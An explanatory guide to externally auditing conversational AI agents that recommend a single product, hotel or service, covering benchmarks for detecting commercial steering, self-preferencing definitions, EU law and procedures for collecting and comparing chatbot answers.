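# How to audit conversational agents that present one option instead of a ranked list

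## Why a single recommendation is harder to audit than a ranked list

A conversational agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that takes requests in ordinary language and recommends something or acts for the user. Chatbots, voice assistants, travel planners and coding tools can all work this way. Search engines and online shops answer such requests with a ranked list, such as ten links or a page of hotels. An agent often gives one option instead, called the *single pick*. For example, it may name a product, book a flight, or write a program around one company's service. The user rarely sees the full *choice set*, which is everything that could have met the request.

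The company behind an agent may own some of the options or have commercial ties to their sellers. These are *affiliated options*. Options that other sellers pay to promote are *sponsored options*. *Steering* is a systematic shift in an agent's picks caused by something other than how well the options serve the user. It can result from a contract, or unintentionally when one supplier's data reaches the agent in better shape than its rivals' data.

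In an external audit, someone without access to the company's code or internal records tests for such a shift by sending requests, recording the replies and looking for a pattern. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods, following a 2014 classification by Sandvig and colleagues. A researcher with a copy of the algorithm can inspect it, but platforms guard their algorithms closely, so most audits rely on what a user could see. Auditors query the service repeatedly, run programs that impersonate users, recruit real users as testers, or ask people what they did online.

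### What a list gives the auditor

An auditor can check a default choice more easily when the alternatives are visible, as they are on Amazon. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's software places one of them in the "Buy Box", the default offer on the product page. This is close to a single recommendation, because a shopper can buy from that seller without looking at the others. But Amazon also lists all the sellers' offers on a separate page, with each seller's average rating, share of positive feedback and number of ratings. An auditor can use that page to check whether the default seller had a better record than the others.

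A ranked list also lets an auditor measure changes in position, such as a hotel's drop from third place to ninth, even if that hotel was never going to come first. A full ranking of ten hotels contains 45 pairwise comparisons (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while a single pick from the same ten contains nine, and only for an auditor who knows which other nine were considered. Omissions are also easier to spot in a list. Somebody may notice that a popular hotel is missing from a list of forty and ask why, but a single recommendation leaves out every hotel except one, so the absence of a popular hotel doesn't stand out.

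Even a ranked list may not show whether a platform is biased. Dash and colleagues point out that there may be no "neutral" design to compare the platform with. For example, Amazon can show how many sales each seller has completed, which helps shoppers but also favours large sellers, including those with ties to Amazon. A tilt towards affiliated products may also reflect shoppers' preferences, which can themselves change with the design of the page. An auditor of single recommendations faces all of these problems with much less evidence.

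### A basket, a favourite and a line of code

In one form of single recommendation, a shopper asks a smart speaker for batteries, hears one product, and a moment later has it in the basket. Amazon gives voice shoppers a much reduced version of its shop because listeners can take in only a little at a time. Dash and colleagues audited both this version and the website.

In a chat, the pick is often a named "best" product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks which phone has the best camera. ChatGPT called the iPhone 17 Pro Max "my pick right now", while Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, called the Oppo Find X9 Ultra "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". Many chat answers do include rivals; 71% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product sorted products into categories.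 These runners-up are some help to an auditor, but they come from the same process as the winner, so a strong competitor that the agent has dropped will be missing from the short list as well.

A single recommendation is least visible when it is a cloud service in generated code. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to let customers upload photographs, and the agent writes code that sends the files to one company's storage. The developer asked for a working feature, not a recommendation, and may never notice that there was a choice of supplier. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) treats a software library or service named in generated code as a form of product mention that directly affects infrastructure and cost.

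### How the main assistants earn money from recommendations

In late 2026, most of the disclosed money around these recommendations comes from labelled advertisements next to the answer. The companies that address the point say the answer itself is not for sale. OpenAI sets out its rules in two help pages from October 2026. *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the responses. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes product suggestions inside an answer as "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Google describes its arrangements for search summaries in *About ads and AI Overviews*, and Qiu and Mei collected other companies' official positions in May 2026.

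| Assistant | Commercial feature | Company's position on the answer | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer, on the Free and Go plans only | Ads have no influence on answers | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below or, in 12 countries, within the overview | Ads within an overview must be relevant to its content | Google, July 2026 |
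| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line that explains their link to the conversation | Ads are separate from the answer | Qiu and Mei, May 2026 |
| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats may inform ads across Meta's platforms | No disclosure of paid placement in answers | Qiu and Mei, May 2026 |
| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases inside the service | Advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products | Qiu and Mei, May 2026 |
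| Claude | No ads | No advertiser influence and no unsolicited product placements | Qiu and Mei, May 2026 |

Advertising in ChatGPT is new and growing fast. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the US trial, which began on 9 February. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, based on figures in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries.

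Google is putting more ads in its AI search results, including inside the answers themselves. In late October it extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, and promised to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Two weeks later, a single AI Mode answer for retail shoppers contained four sponsored placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). The formats Google announced in May include sponsored recommendations integrated into generated answers (Сизов, 2026, *Google розширює пошукову рекламу зі штучним інтелектом по всьому світу*). An auditor who finds a sponsored recommendation in an answer has to decide whether to count it as an ad or as the agent's pick.

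Commission is a separate issue because it is paid on the sale, so it depends on which product the agent picks. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button inside ChatGPT, it planned to charge merchants a fee and said the fee did not affect product results (Fortune, 2025). In its October 2026 account of shopping, OpenAI describes links to sellers' sites and does not mention Instant Checkout.

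An outsider cannot confirm any of these assurances by looking at an answer, and a match between an ad and a recommendation does not refute them. Google selects ads for an overview partly by the overview's content, and OpenAI can use the current chat, including the model's responses, to choose an ad. If ChatGPT recommends a brand of tent and an ad for that brand appears underneath, OpenAI may well have chosen the ad because of the answer. An auditor who counted such matches as steering would find many cases of it even in a system where ads had no influence on the answers.

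### From request to pick

A hypothetical travel assistant names one hotel per request. Its company has a partnership with a hotel chain that owns 20% of the suitable hotels. A user asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for two nights at under €150 a night, and the assistant names one of the chain's hotels. That answer alone is no evidence of steering, because a random choice among the suitable hotels would pick one of the chain's 20% of the time.

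The assistant first has to interpret the request. "Quiet" could mean a side street or soundproof windows, and if the chain's hotels all have soundproof windows, the second reading favors the chain. The assistant may also add criteria that the user never typed. ChatGPT draws on stored memories and custom instructions, and OpenAI gives the example of a user who once said they dislike clowns and now wants a costume for a dog. ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, although this user might have been happy with one. The auditor sees only the request and the final answer, not the criteria the assistant applied or the hotels it excluded because of them.

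The assistant may then ask a question such as "Would you like to collect loyalty points?", which sounds helpful but points the user towards chains. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found at least one such question in 82% of ChatGPT's product-recommending answers, and in well over 90% of those from Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews. The auditor can at least read these questions, but two testers who start with identical words and answer them differently are no longer making the same request.

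The assistant then retrieves candidates from the web, databases or sellers' own data feeds. A business relationship can affect which candidates it finds, even if nobody pays for a recommendation. ChatGPT already receives product data from merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, and OpenAI says this helps their products appear "more accurately and completely". Other merchants can apply to send a feed. Suppose the hotel chain sends live prices and most independent hotels do not, so the search returns 20 hotels, 8 of them the chain's. If the assistant gave each of those 20 an equal chance, it would name the chain 40% of the time, twice the chain's share of the suitable hotels.

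How much of an agent's retrieval an outsider can see depends on the point of access, which can be the *interface* (the app or website that consumers use) or the *API* (the programming access that companies sell to developers). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API lists both the pages that a search returned and the citations in the answer, while Gemini's lists only the sources that the answer used. They also found that an API and its interface often display different sources for the same question, so an API's record may not show what a consumer's agent retrieved.

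When people talk about bias, they usually mean bias in the selection step, where an outsider sees only the chosen option. The company could bias selection through training or through standing instructions that users never see. Bias could also come from what the model learned about famous hotel brands. OpenAI says that the factors behind ChatGPT's product choices include responses the model generates before it considers new search results. The weight of each factor can also change, with price counting for more when the user states a budget. The same question can produce a different product an hour later, so each answer is one sample from a distribution that the auditor has to estimate.

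The assistant then phrases its choice. "A reliable choice near the river" and "the best hotel for you" can describe the same hotel. The auditor can read the wording but cannot see how the assistant would have described a rival. Labels also need careful reading. OpenAI warns that "Budget-friendly" on a ChatGPT product might mean that reviewers often mention good value, and that the first price shown may not be the lowest available.

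Finally, the assistant may act on its recommendation. Booking a room involves further choices, such as which website to use, which rate to accept and whether to add breakfast. Even an assistant that chooses the hotel fairly can book it through an affiliated seller at a worse price. To observe this, the auditor has to continue to the payment page or past it, which makes every repetition slower and more expensive.

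Qiu and Mei give a definition that makes clear what the outsider lacks. They measure commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here *x* is the promoted option, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the context of the request and *π* the commercial intervention, such as a partnership. *do* means that somebody sets the intervention deliberately rather than just observing it, and *∅* means no intervention. If the invented assistant names the chain in 35% of answers with the partnership in force and would name it in 20% without it, the influence is 15 percentage points. An auditor can estimate the 35% by repeating requests, but only the company can switch the partnership off and measure the 20%.

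The difference also doesn't show what caused it. Qiu and Mei note that a payment, a company's preference for its own products and a seller's manipulation of the agent from outside can all look alike in the answers. But each needs a different remedy: disclosure for the payment, antitrust enforcement for the self-preference and better security for the manipulation.

The chain's 20% share of suitable hotels is a good substitute for the missing probability only if the chain's hotels suit these travellers about as well, on average, as the other 80% do.

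## Deciding what counts as steering

In the hotel example, the travel assistant names its partner chain in 35% of its answers. This is the chain's *choice rate*, the share of repeated answers in which an agent picks a given option or kind of option. The chain owns only 20% of the suitable hotels, but if its rooms are quieter than most, an honest assistant will often name it to people who ask for quiet. Users' preferences can also raise the rate, for example if many have told the assistant that they collect the chain's loyalty points.

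Favouring popular items is harder to classify. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025) point out in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* that recommender systems tend to favour items that are already popular, even if the platform doesn't want to promote them. A hotel's popularity is decent evidence of quality when it comes from guests liking the place. If it comes from decades of advertising by the owner, it mostly reflects past spending, and an assistant that relies on it will preserve the advantage that the advertising gave the hotel.

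Garcia Pires and colleagues also describe an advantage that a platform can give its own products without changing the algorithm. Because the platform knows its ranking rules, it can write complete, well-structured descriptions for these products, while outside sellers often supply incomplete ones. The better-described products become more visible and attract more clicks, which raise them further. This counts as steering if it shifts the agent's picks towards products that are no better for the user.

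To interpret the 35%, an auditor therefore needs a *benchmark*, a choice rate or best option to compare the agent's picks with. Ideally it would come from an agent that served only the user's interests. Nobody can observe such an agent, so the auditor has to define what it would do and then find a workable substitute.

### Haupt's definition

Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, defines what it means for a platform not to favour its own products. The definition adapts a method from research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether a decision depends on a sensitive attribute such as a person's race. For a platform, the sensitive attribute is whether it owns the product or has a tie to the seller. Each offer *i* has the following variables:

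- *Aᵢ* is 1 if the offer is affiliated with the platform and 0 if it is not.
- *Xᵢ* stands for the features that an observer can see, such as price and reviews.
- *Rᵢ* is the placement that the platform gives the offer. For an agent that names one option, it is 1 for the pick and 0 for everything else.
- *Yᵢ* is the outcome, such as a click or a purchase.
- *Y′ᵢ* is the platform's prediction of that outcome under each possible placement *r*.
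- *Cᵢ* is the competition, meaning the features and affiliations of all the other offers.

The predictions first have to be calibrated:

$$E[Y'_{ir} \mid X_i, A_i, C_i] = E[Y_i \mid X_i, A_i, C_i, do(R_i = r)]$$

The left side is the predicted outcome for the offer in placement *r*, and the right side is the average outcome if somebody deliberately puts it there. If a shop predicts that 11% of shoppers will click certain offers when they are featured, about 11% should click when the shop features them. This has to hold for the shop's own offers and for everyone else's.

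A platform then avoids preferencing if

$$A_i \perp\!\!\!\perp R_i \mid Y'_i, C_i$$

In words, once the predictions and the competition are fixed, knowing the affiliation doesn't help an observer predict placement any better. Affiliation can still influence the pick, but only by changing the prediction of how well the option will do.

Suppose the travel assistant predicts, for each hotel, the chance that a particular user will be happy with it. If a chain hotel and an independent hotel both score 80% against the same competitors, the rule requires the assistant to be equally likely to pick either. If the chain hotel scores 85% instead, the assistant may favour it, even if the extra five points come from belonging to the chain, perhaps because the chain honours late bookings more reliably.

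Haupt adds a second condition, that the prediction should carry no further information about the outcome once affiliation, placement and competition are known. As written, this seems too strict because it does not hold the offer's own features fixed, and any useful prediction depends on those. For an audit, the condition on placement matters more.

That condition forbids bias in either direction, so a company that disadvantaged its own products to look fair would also fail. Haupt notes that a regulator who wants to ban only self-preferencing can relax the condition. The affiliated option must then be no more likely to get the good placement than an unaffiliated one with the same prediction.

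The definition applies directly to AI agents that shop for people. *R* is the solution the agent proposes, and *Y′* is its prediction of the user's satisfaction or success. Haupt warns that such an agent can favour an affiliate well before the final choice, when it decides which merchants to consider, which pages to open and what to summarise. A platform that steers people through several channels fails the test if it shows favouritism in any one of them. The travel assistant would therefore fail even if it chose fairly from a biased shortlist.

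The choice of outcome is a weak point. On shopping platforms the usual outcomes are clicks and purchases, and Haupt claims only that these show which products consumers treat as similar, not that they measure merit. People click on familiar brands, and they may accept an agent's pick because they saw no other. A hotel that many users book and later regret would score well on bookings and badly on satisfaction. Two auditors who agree on the formula could disagree about the same assistant because one measured bookings and the other complaints.

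### A shop that features one offer

Haupt illustrates the definition with a shop that puts exactly one offer in a prominent position, much like Amazon's Buy Box. When shown there, the shop's own offers get clicks from 12% of shoppers, and third-party offers with comparable features get 10%. The two-point gap doesn't show favouritism, because the shop's own offers may be more attractive in ways that the recorded features miss.

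An experiment can help explain the gap. The shop takes offers with identical predicted merit and randomly chooses which to feature. Featuring an offer should raise its clicks, whoever sells it. If the shop's own offers and third-party offers then get equally many clicks, Haupt concludes that the shop is not self-preferencing and that the original gap reflected merit. If the shop's own offers still get more clicks, Haupt reads this as a sign of self-preferencing.

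Both readings conclude slightly more than the experiment supports, because it measures clicks and the definition concerns placement. Suppose that own offers with a predicted click rate of 11% reach 13%, while third-party offers with the same prediction reach 11%. The predictions underrate the shop's own offers, so a shop that followed them would feature its own offers too rarely. Equal click rates show only that the predictions are not skewed toward either group, and the shop could still ignore the predictions when choosing which offer to feature.

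The auditor also needs to know which offers the shop normally features. If it features 30% of its own offers with a predicted rate of 11%, but only 20% of third-party offers with the same prediction and similar competition, it fails the definition even if every prediction is accurate. An outside auditor usually lacks this evidence, because the company holds the predictions, if the agent makes explicit ones at all, and only the company can randomise what its real users see. Haupt therefore designed the full test for companies to run themselves.

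### Controlling for features or comparing outcomes

Outside researchers have mostly used two simpler tests. In the first, the researcher collects the features of each option and checks whether affiliated options still win more often than unaffiliated ones with the same features. A typical version is a regression:

$$P(\text{pick}) = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma X$$

Here *γ* is the effect of features such as price and rating, and *β* is the advantage affiliated options still have after accounting for those features. The researcher interprets a positive *β* as favouritism. This approach is cheap and easy to explain, and it works with data that an outsider can collect.

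Comparing how often an assistant names a chain with the chain's share of similar hotels can mislead when the data omit something that users care about. Suppose a city has 100 hotels with similar prices, stars and guest ratings, and one chain owns 20 of them. The booking data don't include noise, but 16 of the chain's 20 hotels are quiet, compared with 32 of the other 80. An assistant that chose at random from the 48 quiet hotels would name the chain 33% of the time (16 ÷ 48). The auditor, who sees 100 similar hotels, would expect 20% and report 13 points of steering, even though the assistant didn't favor the chain.

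Controlling for some features causes the opposite error because they stand in for ownership. On Amazon, Haupt notes, the shipping method, return policy and seller rating can all correlate closely with whether Amazon is the seller. In the hotel example, if all of the chain's hotels and no others offer loyalty points, an assistant could favour the chain by giving extra weight to points. If the auditor controls for points, the regression attributes the extra picks to them and the chain's apparent advantage disappears.

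Leaving points out brings back the first error, because some travellers do value them. Haupt's solution is to let such a feature affect the ranking only through the prediction of how well a hotel will serve the user. An auditor who can't see that prediction can at least run the regression with and without the suspicious feature. If the result changes a lot, the test is inconclusive.

This test relies on a rule Haupt calls "unawareness": options with the same visible features should get the same treatment, whoever owns them. Several economists reject the rule because products can look similar in a dataset without being equally desirable to buyers. A strict version would also stop a platform from acting on real advantages of its own products, such as more reliable delivery.

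The second test compares outcomes. If an assistant accepts weaker hotels from its partner than from anyone else, the partner's hotels should disappoint more guests. Suppose 80% of guests like the independent hotels it picks and 70% like those it picks from the partner chain. The assistant could have pleased more people by naming the chain less often. The auditor doesn't need a complete list of features, because the guests' reactions already reflect noise, service and everything else missing from the dataset. By this test, the 12% and 10% in Haupt's shop are no evidence that the shop held its own offers to a lower standard.

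But averages can hide a lower standard. An assistant might require a 75% chance of satisfaction from independent hotels and only 65% from the chain. If the chain also owns several hotels that please 95% of guests, its average could still be higher than the independents'. A better test compares the weakest hotels the assistant picked from each group, or estimates what would have happened if it had picked different ones. That requires random variation in placement, or an outside event that mimics it, as well as data on what users did next, which auditors of a chat assistant seldom have.

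Haupt prefers the logic of the outcome test, provided someone can estimate causes properly. For an outsider without company data, it is more practical to choose a benchmark and state its assumptions.

### Benchmarks that an outsider can use

Every benchmark in the table stands in for the missing agent that cares only about the user.

| Benchmark | What the auditor compares with the agent's picks | Assumption |
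|---|---|---|
| The company's own ranked list | The top result when the same request goes to the company's search page or shop | The list has no tilt of its own and answers the same request |
| Unaffiliated agents | The picks of agents whose companies have no tie to the option | Without the tie, the audited agent would pick much as they do |
| The same agent without user data | The picks it makes for a blank account | The blank account's picks are fair, and users' real preferences do not explain the change |
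| The best option under a stated criterion | The option that wins on, for example, total price | The auditor knows the whole choice set, and the criterion matches what the user wants |
| Random assignment of sponsorship | The picks when chance decides which option the agent sees described as sponsored | The agent reacts to the description as it would to a real commercial tie |
| Human preference | The choices of people who see the same options | These people resemble the agent's users, and the display does not sway them |

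Random assignment is the best way to deal with differences in quality that the auditor hasn't measured. If chance decides which of ten hotels is labeled "sponsored", then over many rounds the sponsored hotels are as quiet, cheap and popular as the rest, and any extra picks must come from the label. But this tests only the label's effect. The company may never tell its agent who pays, and a null result would not rule out that it influences the picks through training or through the data it supplies.

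Comparing the agent's answers with those given to a blank account can reveal steering that depends on who is asking, such as more expensive hotels for people who seem rich. It can't detect a bias that applies to everybody, such as favouring one hotel chain, because the chain would appear just as often in the blank account's answers. Using human preferences as the baseline avoids the company's data, but a panel of ordinary travellers may also favour big brands and so make a biased agent look fair.

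The right benchmark depends on the accusation. An auditor who claims that a company treats its partner better than the company's rivals would has to compare its agent with unaffiliated ones. To claim that users overpay, the auditor needs the full set of options and their prices, whatever the company's motives.

### Three benchmarks for one hotel chain

Suppose an auditor asks the travel assistant for a quiet hotel under €150 in each of several hundred cities, enough that chance has little effect on the results. The assistant names the partner chain in 35% of its answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

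On the company's ordinary hotel search page, one of the chain's hotels tops the list 34% of the time for the same cities and filters. The assistant's rate differs by one percentage point, which suggests that the assistant isn't steering.

Next, the auditor puts the same requests to several assistants with no tie to the chain. These assistants name the chain in 24% of their answers, so the gap is 11 points. Finally, the auditor finds, for each city, the cheapest hotel that meets the request. That hotel belongs to the chain in 15% of cities, so against this baseline the gap is 20 points.

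All three comparisons could be accurate. The ranked list shows that the assistant gives the chain about the same advantage as the search page does. If the partnership has biased both toward the chain, comparing them won't reveal it. The unaffiliated assistants avoid this problem, but they may lack the chain's live prices and so overlook some good rooms, which would exaggerate the gap. They may also have learned from the same travel articles that mention the chain constantly. In that case, 24% is too high and the true gap is larger.

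These users asked for a quiet hotel within a price limit, so the cheapest hotel is a poor guide to what they wanted. If the auditor ranks the hotels by measured noise, the chain might have the best one in 40% of cities. The assistant would then name the chain five percentage points *less* often than it should. An auditor who chooses between price and noise after seeing the answers can conclude either that the assistant favors the chain or that it doesn't, so the auditor must choose the criterion and write it down beforehand.

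These numbers most plausibly mean that the chain has an advantage it wouldn't have with other assistants, that it has the same advantage on the company's search page, and that quieter rooms may explain part of it. This conclusion is less definite than "11 points of steering", but it gives the auditor two things to check next, noise and the search page.

Whether Amazon appears to favor its own products can depend on what researchers measure. Garcia Pires and colleagues report that Waldfogel analyzed more than 8 million search results and found that Amazon's own products ranked an average of 24 positions higher than similar third-party listings. Jürgensmeier and Skiera instead measured products' total visibility across the site, including carousels and notifications, and found little evidence of systematic self-preferencing in three countries. Both results can be true, because a product can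 rank high in search and still get an ordinary amount of exposure overall.

### What European law covers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) restricts favouritism by "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with customers. Article 6(5) forbids them to treat their own products and services "more favourably" than similar third-party ones when they rank, index or crawl. It also requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

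The definition of "ranking" in Article 2(22) covers an assistant that names only one hotel. It defines ranking as the relative prominence of goods or services offered through several kinds of platform, including virtual assistants, or the relevance that search engines give to results. It applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". Article 2(23) also counts a direct answer, in text or by voice, as a search result.

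Article 2(12) describes a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that books a room clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only names a hotel does, because a mention may not count as providing access to a service.

In practice the ban is much narrower. It binds a gatekeeper only for services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has listed in a designation decision, and only from six months after the listing. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the list had 23 services from seven companies in April 2026. None was listed as a virtual assistant, and OpenAI was not among the companies. The Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should be designated in that category.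 In August it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law with duties such as risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

Google Search is on the list, and in July 2026 the European Commission decided that it had broken Article 6(5). The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) concludes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, ranks its own services, including those for hotels, flights and shopping, more favourably than similar services from other companies. The Commission objected to the placement of Alphabet's services at the top of the page and to their enhanced visuals and filters, and it fined Google €460 million.

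*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three-part test that the decision applies. The test is met if Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from the search engine and appears with its results, third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks, and Alphabet treats its own service more favourably. Rijo notes that the finding does not include AI Overviews. The definitions in Article 2 seem broad enough to cover a single answer inside Google Search, but this decision doesn't settle how the Commission would apply them to one.

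Even if the Commission designated the travel assistant, its 11-point gap would not by itself show that the company had broken the ban on self-preferencing. The ban stops a gatekeeper from favouring products "offered by the gatekeeper itself" over those of third parties. That term includes products from businesses the gatekeeper controls, but the hotel chain is only a commercial partner. An auditor might still argue that secretly preferring a partner violates the duty to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. That argument would depend as much on the terms of the partnership as on the choice rate.

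## Collecting the answers that ordinary users receive

A choice rate of 35% describes what travellers experience only if the auditor's answers resemble theirs. An assistant may pick a different option in Amsterdam than in Boston, on a paid plan than on a free one, or after twenty messages than at the start of a conversation. An auditor who ignores these differences may mistake an effect of location for steering, or miss real steering because the answers vary too much.

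Search engine auditors faced most of these problems more than a decade ago, and their methods still work, although their numbers are out of date.

### Lessons from search-engine audits

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, assess the usual kinds of audit. Reading an algorithm's code can reveal little about what it does, even when the code is public. For example, expert programmers disagreed about what part of Reddit's published ranking code did. Asking users what they saw doesn't disturb the platform, but their memories are unreliable. If one group reports worse results, auditors also can't easily tell whether the platform treated that group differently or its members asked for different things.

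An auditor can use sock puppets, programs that pose as particular users, to vary one characteristic and keep the rest fixed. Sandvig and colleagues considered paid or volunteer testers the most promising option, partly because a human tester is less likely than a script to break a platform's rules.

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) examines how much Google tailored its results to individuals. Two people who type the same words can get different results even without personalization, because Google updates its index, its data centres are not perfectly synchronised, and it runs experiments on some visitors. To limit these differences, the researchers had all their test accounts search for the same words at the same moment, from neighbouring network addresses and through the same Google server.

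To measure the remaining noise, they added a control account that exactly duplicated one of the test accounts. Any difference between the results of two identical accounts must be noise, so only differences beyond that level count as personalisation. They then recruited 200 people to run 80 searches each, and sent every search from two fresh accounts at the same time. After subtracting the noise, they attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalisation. That figure describes Google in 2012 and can't be applied to an assistant in 2026, but subtracting the noise is still useful. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) applies the same method to chat models, with invented buyers in place of accounts.

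Auditors of chat assistants need such duplicates even more, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.

### The procedure, step by step

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to the same two companies' APIs, and to Google Search, where they recorded any AI Overview. They asked each question three times in each of these five conditions, for a total of 1,755 attempts, and got 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google searches where their software could not recover an overview.

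The first step is to find requests that real people make. Researchers who write their own tend to write tidy sentences and may word them in ways that prompt the answer they suspect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two collections of conversations between people and language models. A small model flagged 3,432 messages as likely requests for buying advice. Annotators practised on 593 of them, checked the other 2,839 and confirmed 2,528, which became a dataset called ConsumerQ. Nobody checked the messages the model rejected, and users in both collections tend to be interested in technology. The dataset therefore shows how people phrase such requests but not how common they are. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, also bases its questions on what people search for.

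For the audit, the researchers chose broad questions about physical goods, with at most one requirement and no price, place, date or named product. Half of the questions have eight words or fewer, and the researchers submitted them with the original spelling mistakes. Broad questions make the answers easy to compare. But these criteria would have excluded the request for a quiet Lisbon hotel under €150, which includes a place and a price and isn't about a physical good, so the results may not apply to requests that leave the agent fewer options.

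The auditor has to choose whether to collect answers through the consumer interface or the API. A claim about the answers consumers receive requires data from the interface, because the API can return a different answer to the same prompt.

Auditors have to keep location and language fixed, because an unnoticed difference in either can look like a difference in treatment. In 2012, Hannak and colleagues found that searches from different US states usually differed by about one result in ten. Nine of the 22 machines they rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia were getting British results, probably because a database had placed their IP addresses in the wrong country. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their requests through household internet connections in the Netherlands. They set the browser for ChatGPT and Gemini to English and Amsterdam time, and checked the country before each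 session of Google searches. Such settings are harder to match in an API. OpenAI's API accepts an approximate location for the user, but Gemini's does not.

Stored memories and past chats can change an answer, so the same researchers used logged-out sessions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used paid accounts with memory and history switched off. Both choices remove personalisation, which is part of what regular users experience. The subscription plan can also matter. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which get no ads. That suited their study of accuracy, but an auditor looking for advertisers' influence would need accounts that can receive ads.

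Each request should start in a fresh session, because earlier requests may affect the answer. Hannak and colleagues searched Google from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second search returned the Boston shop, but also results about the chain in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between searches. Waiting doesn't help within a chat, because the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues opened a new browser profile for every ChatGPT and Gemini request. They kept a persistent profile for their Google searches, so earlier searches could have affected later results.

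Repeating each question keeps the auditor from mistaking one random answer for the usual one. The researchers ran their three repeats as separate passes, typically waiting about two hours before asking the same question again. Three repeats can reveal variation, but they are far too few to estimate how often the agent chooses a given option for any one question.

They also shuffled the questions before each pass. With a fixed order, the phone questions might always run in the morning and the laptop questions in the evening, and a change the company made at noon would look like a difference between phones and laptops. To keep the website and API answers comparable, they sent each API request a fraction of a second after capturing the website's answer. Wang and colleagues went further and held back every session until all were ready to submit. In their data, the hour and the day explained almost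 none of the variation in correct answers. That is only mildly reassuring for a shopping audit, because prices and stock change much faster than the answers to test questions.

The auditor should save more than the text of the answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stored the page as displayed, screenshots, and the network traffic between the browser and the company. The screenshots show what a consumer saw, including labels. The traffic contains details that may not appear on the screen, such as search activity and the data behind ChatGPT's product displays. If the auditor later finds a mistake in the software that reads the answers, they can fix it and rerun it on the saved records instead of asking every question again.

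The record should also include the date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested the same named model through the API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

The auditor then has to decide what each answer recommended. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a language model for this and compared its labels with human ones on a sample. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.88 for the lists of recommended products but only 0.44 for whether an answer gave one main recommendation plus alternatives, and the researchers left the second measure out of their results. This is a problem for an audit of single picks, which depends on that judgement.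 Asking the agent for one product avoids some of this problem but makes the request less natural.

### What the September 2026 audit found

The researchers collected 836 answers from the three consumer services, and 700 of them recommended at least one product or brand. The percentages in the table refer to those 700. An overlap of 0 means nothing in common, and the maximum is 1. The source overlaps compare websites rather than individual pages.

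| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls some product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Product overlap between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Source overlap between repeats | 0.260 | 0.298 | 0.459 |
| Source overlap between interface and API | 0.120 | 0.148 | No API tested |

The overlaps are averages of a measure called the Jaccard index:

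$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

*A* and *B* are the sets of products in two answers. The top of the fraction is the number of products in both, and the bottom is the number of different products in either. Suppose one answer recommends the tents Alder, Birch and Cedar, and another recommends Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. They share two of four tents, so the index is 0.5.

Inconsistent product names lower the index. The software counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. If two answers recommend the same three phones but name that one differently, they seem to share two of four products, and the index falls from 1 to 0.5. The product overlaps in the table are therefore lower bounds, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat them as such. A service that varies its product names more than the others would also look less consistent than it is.

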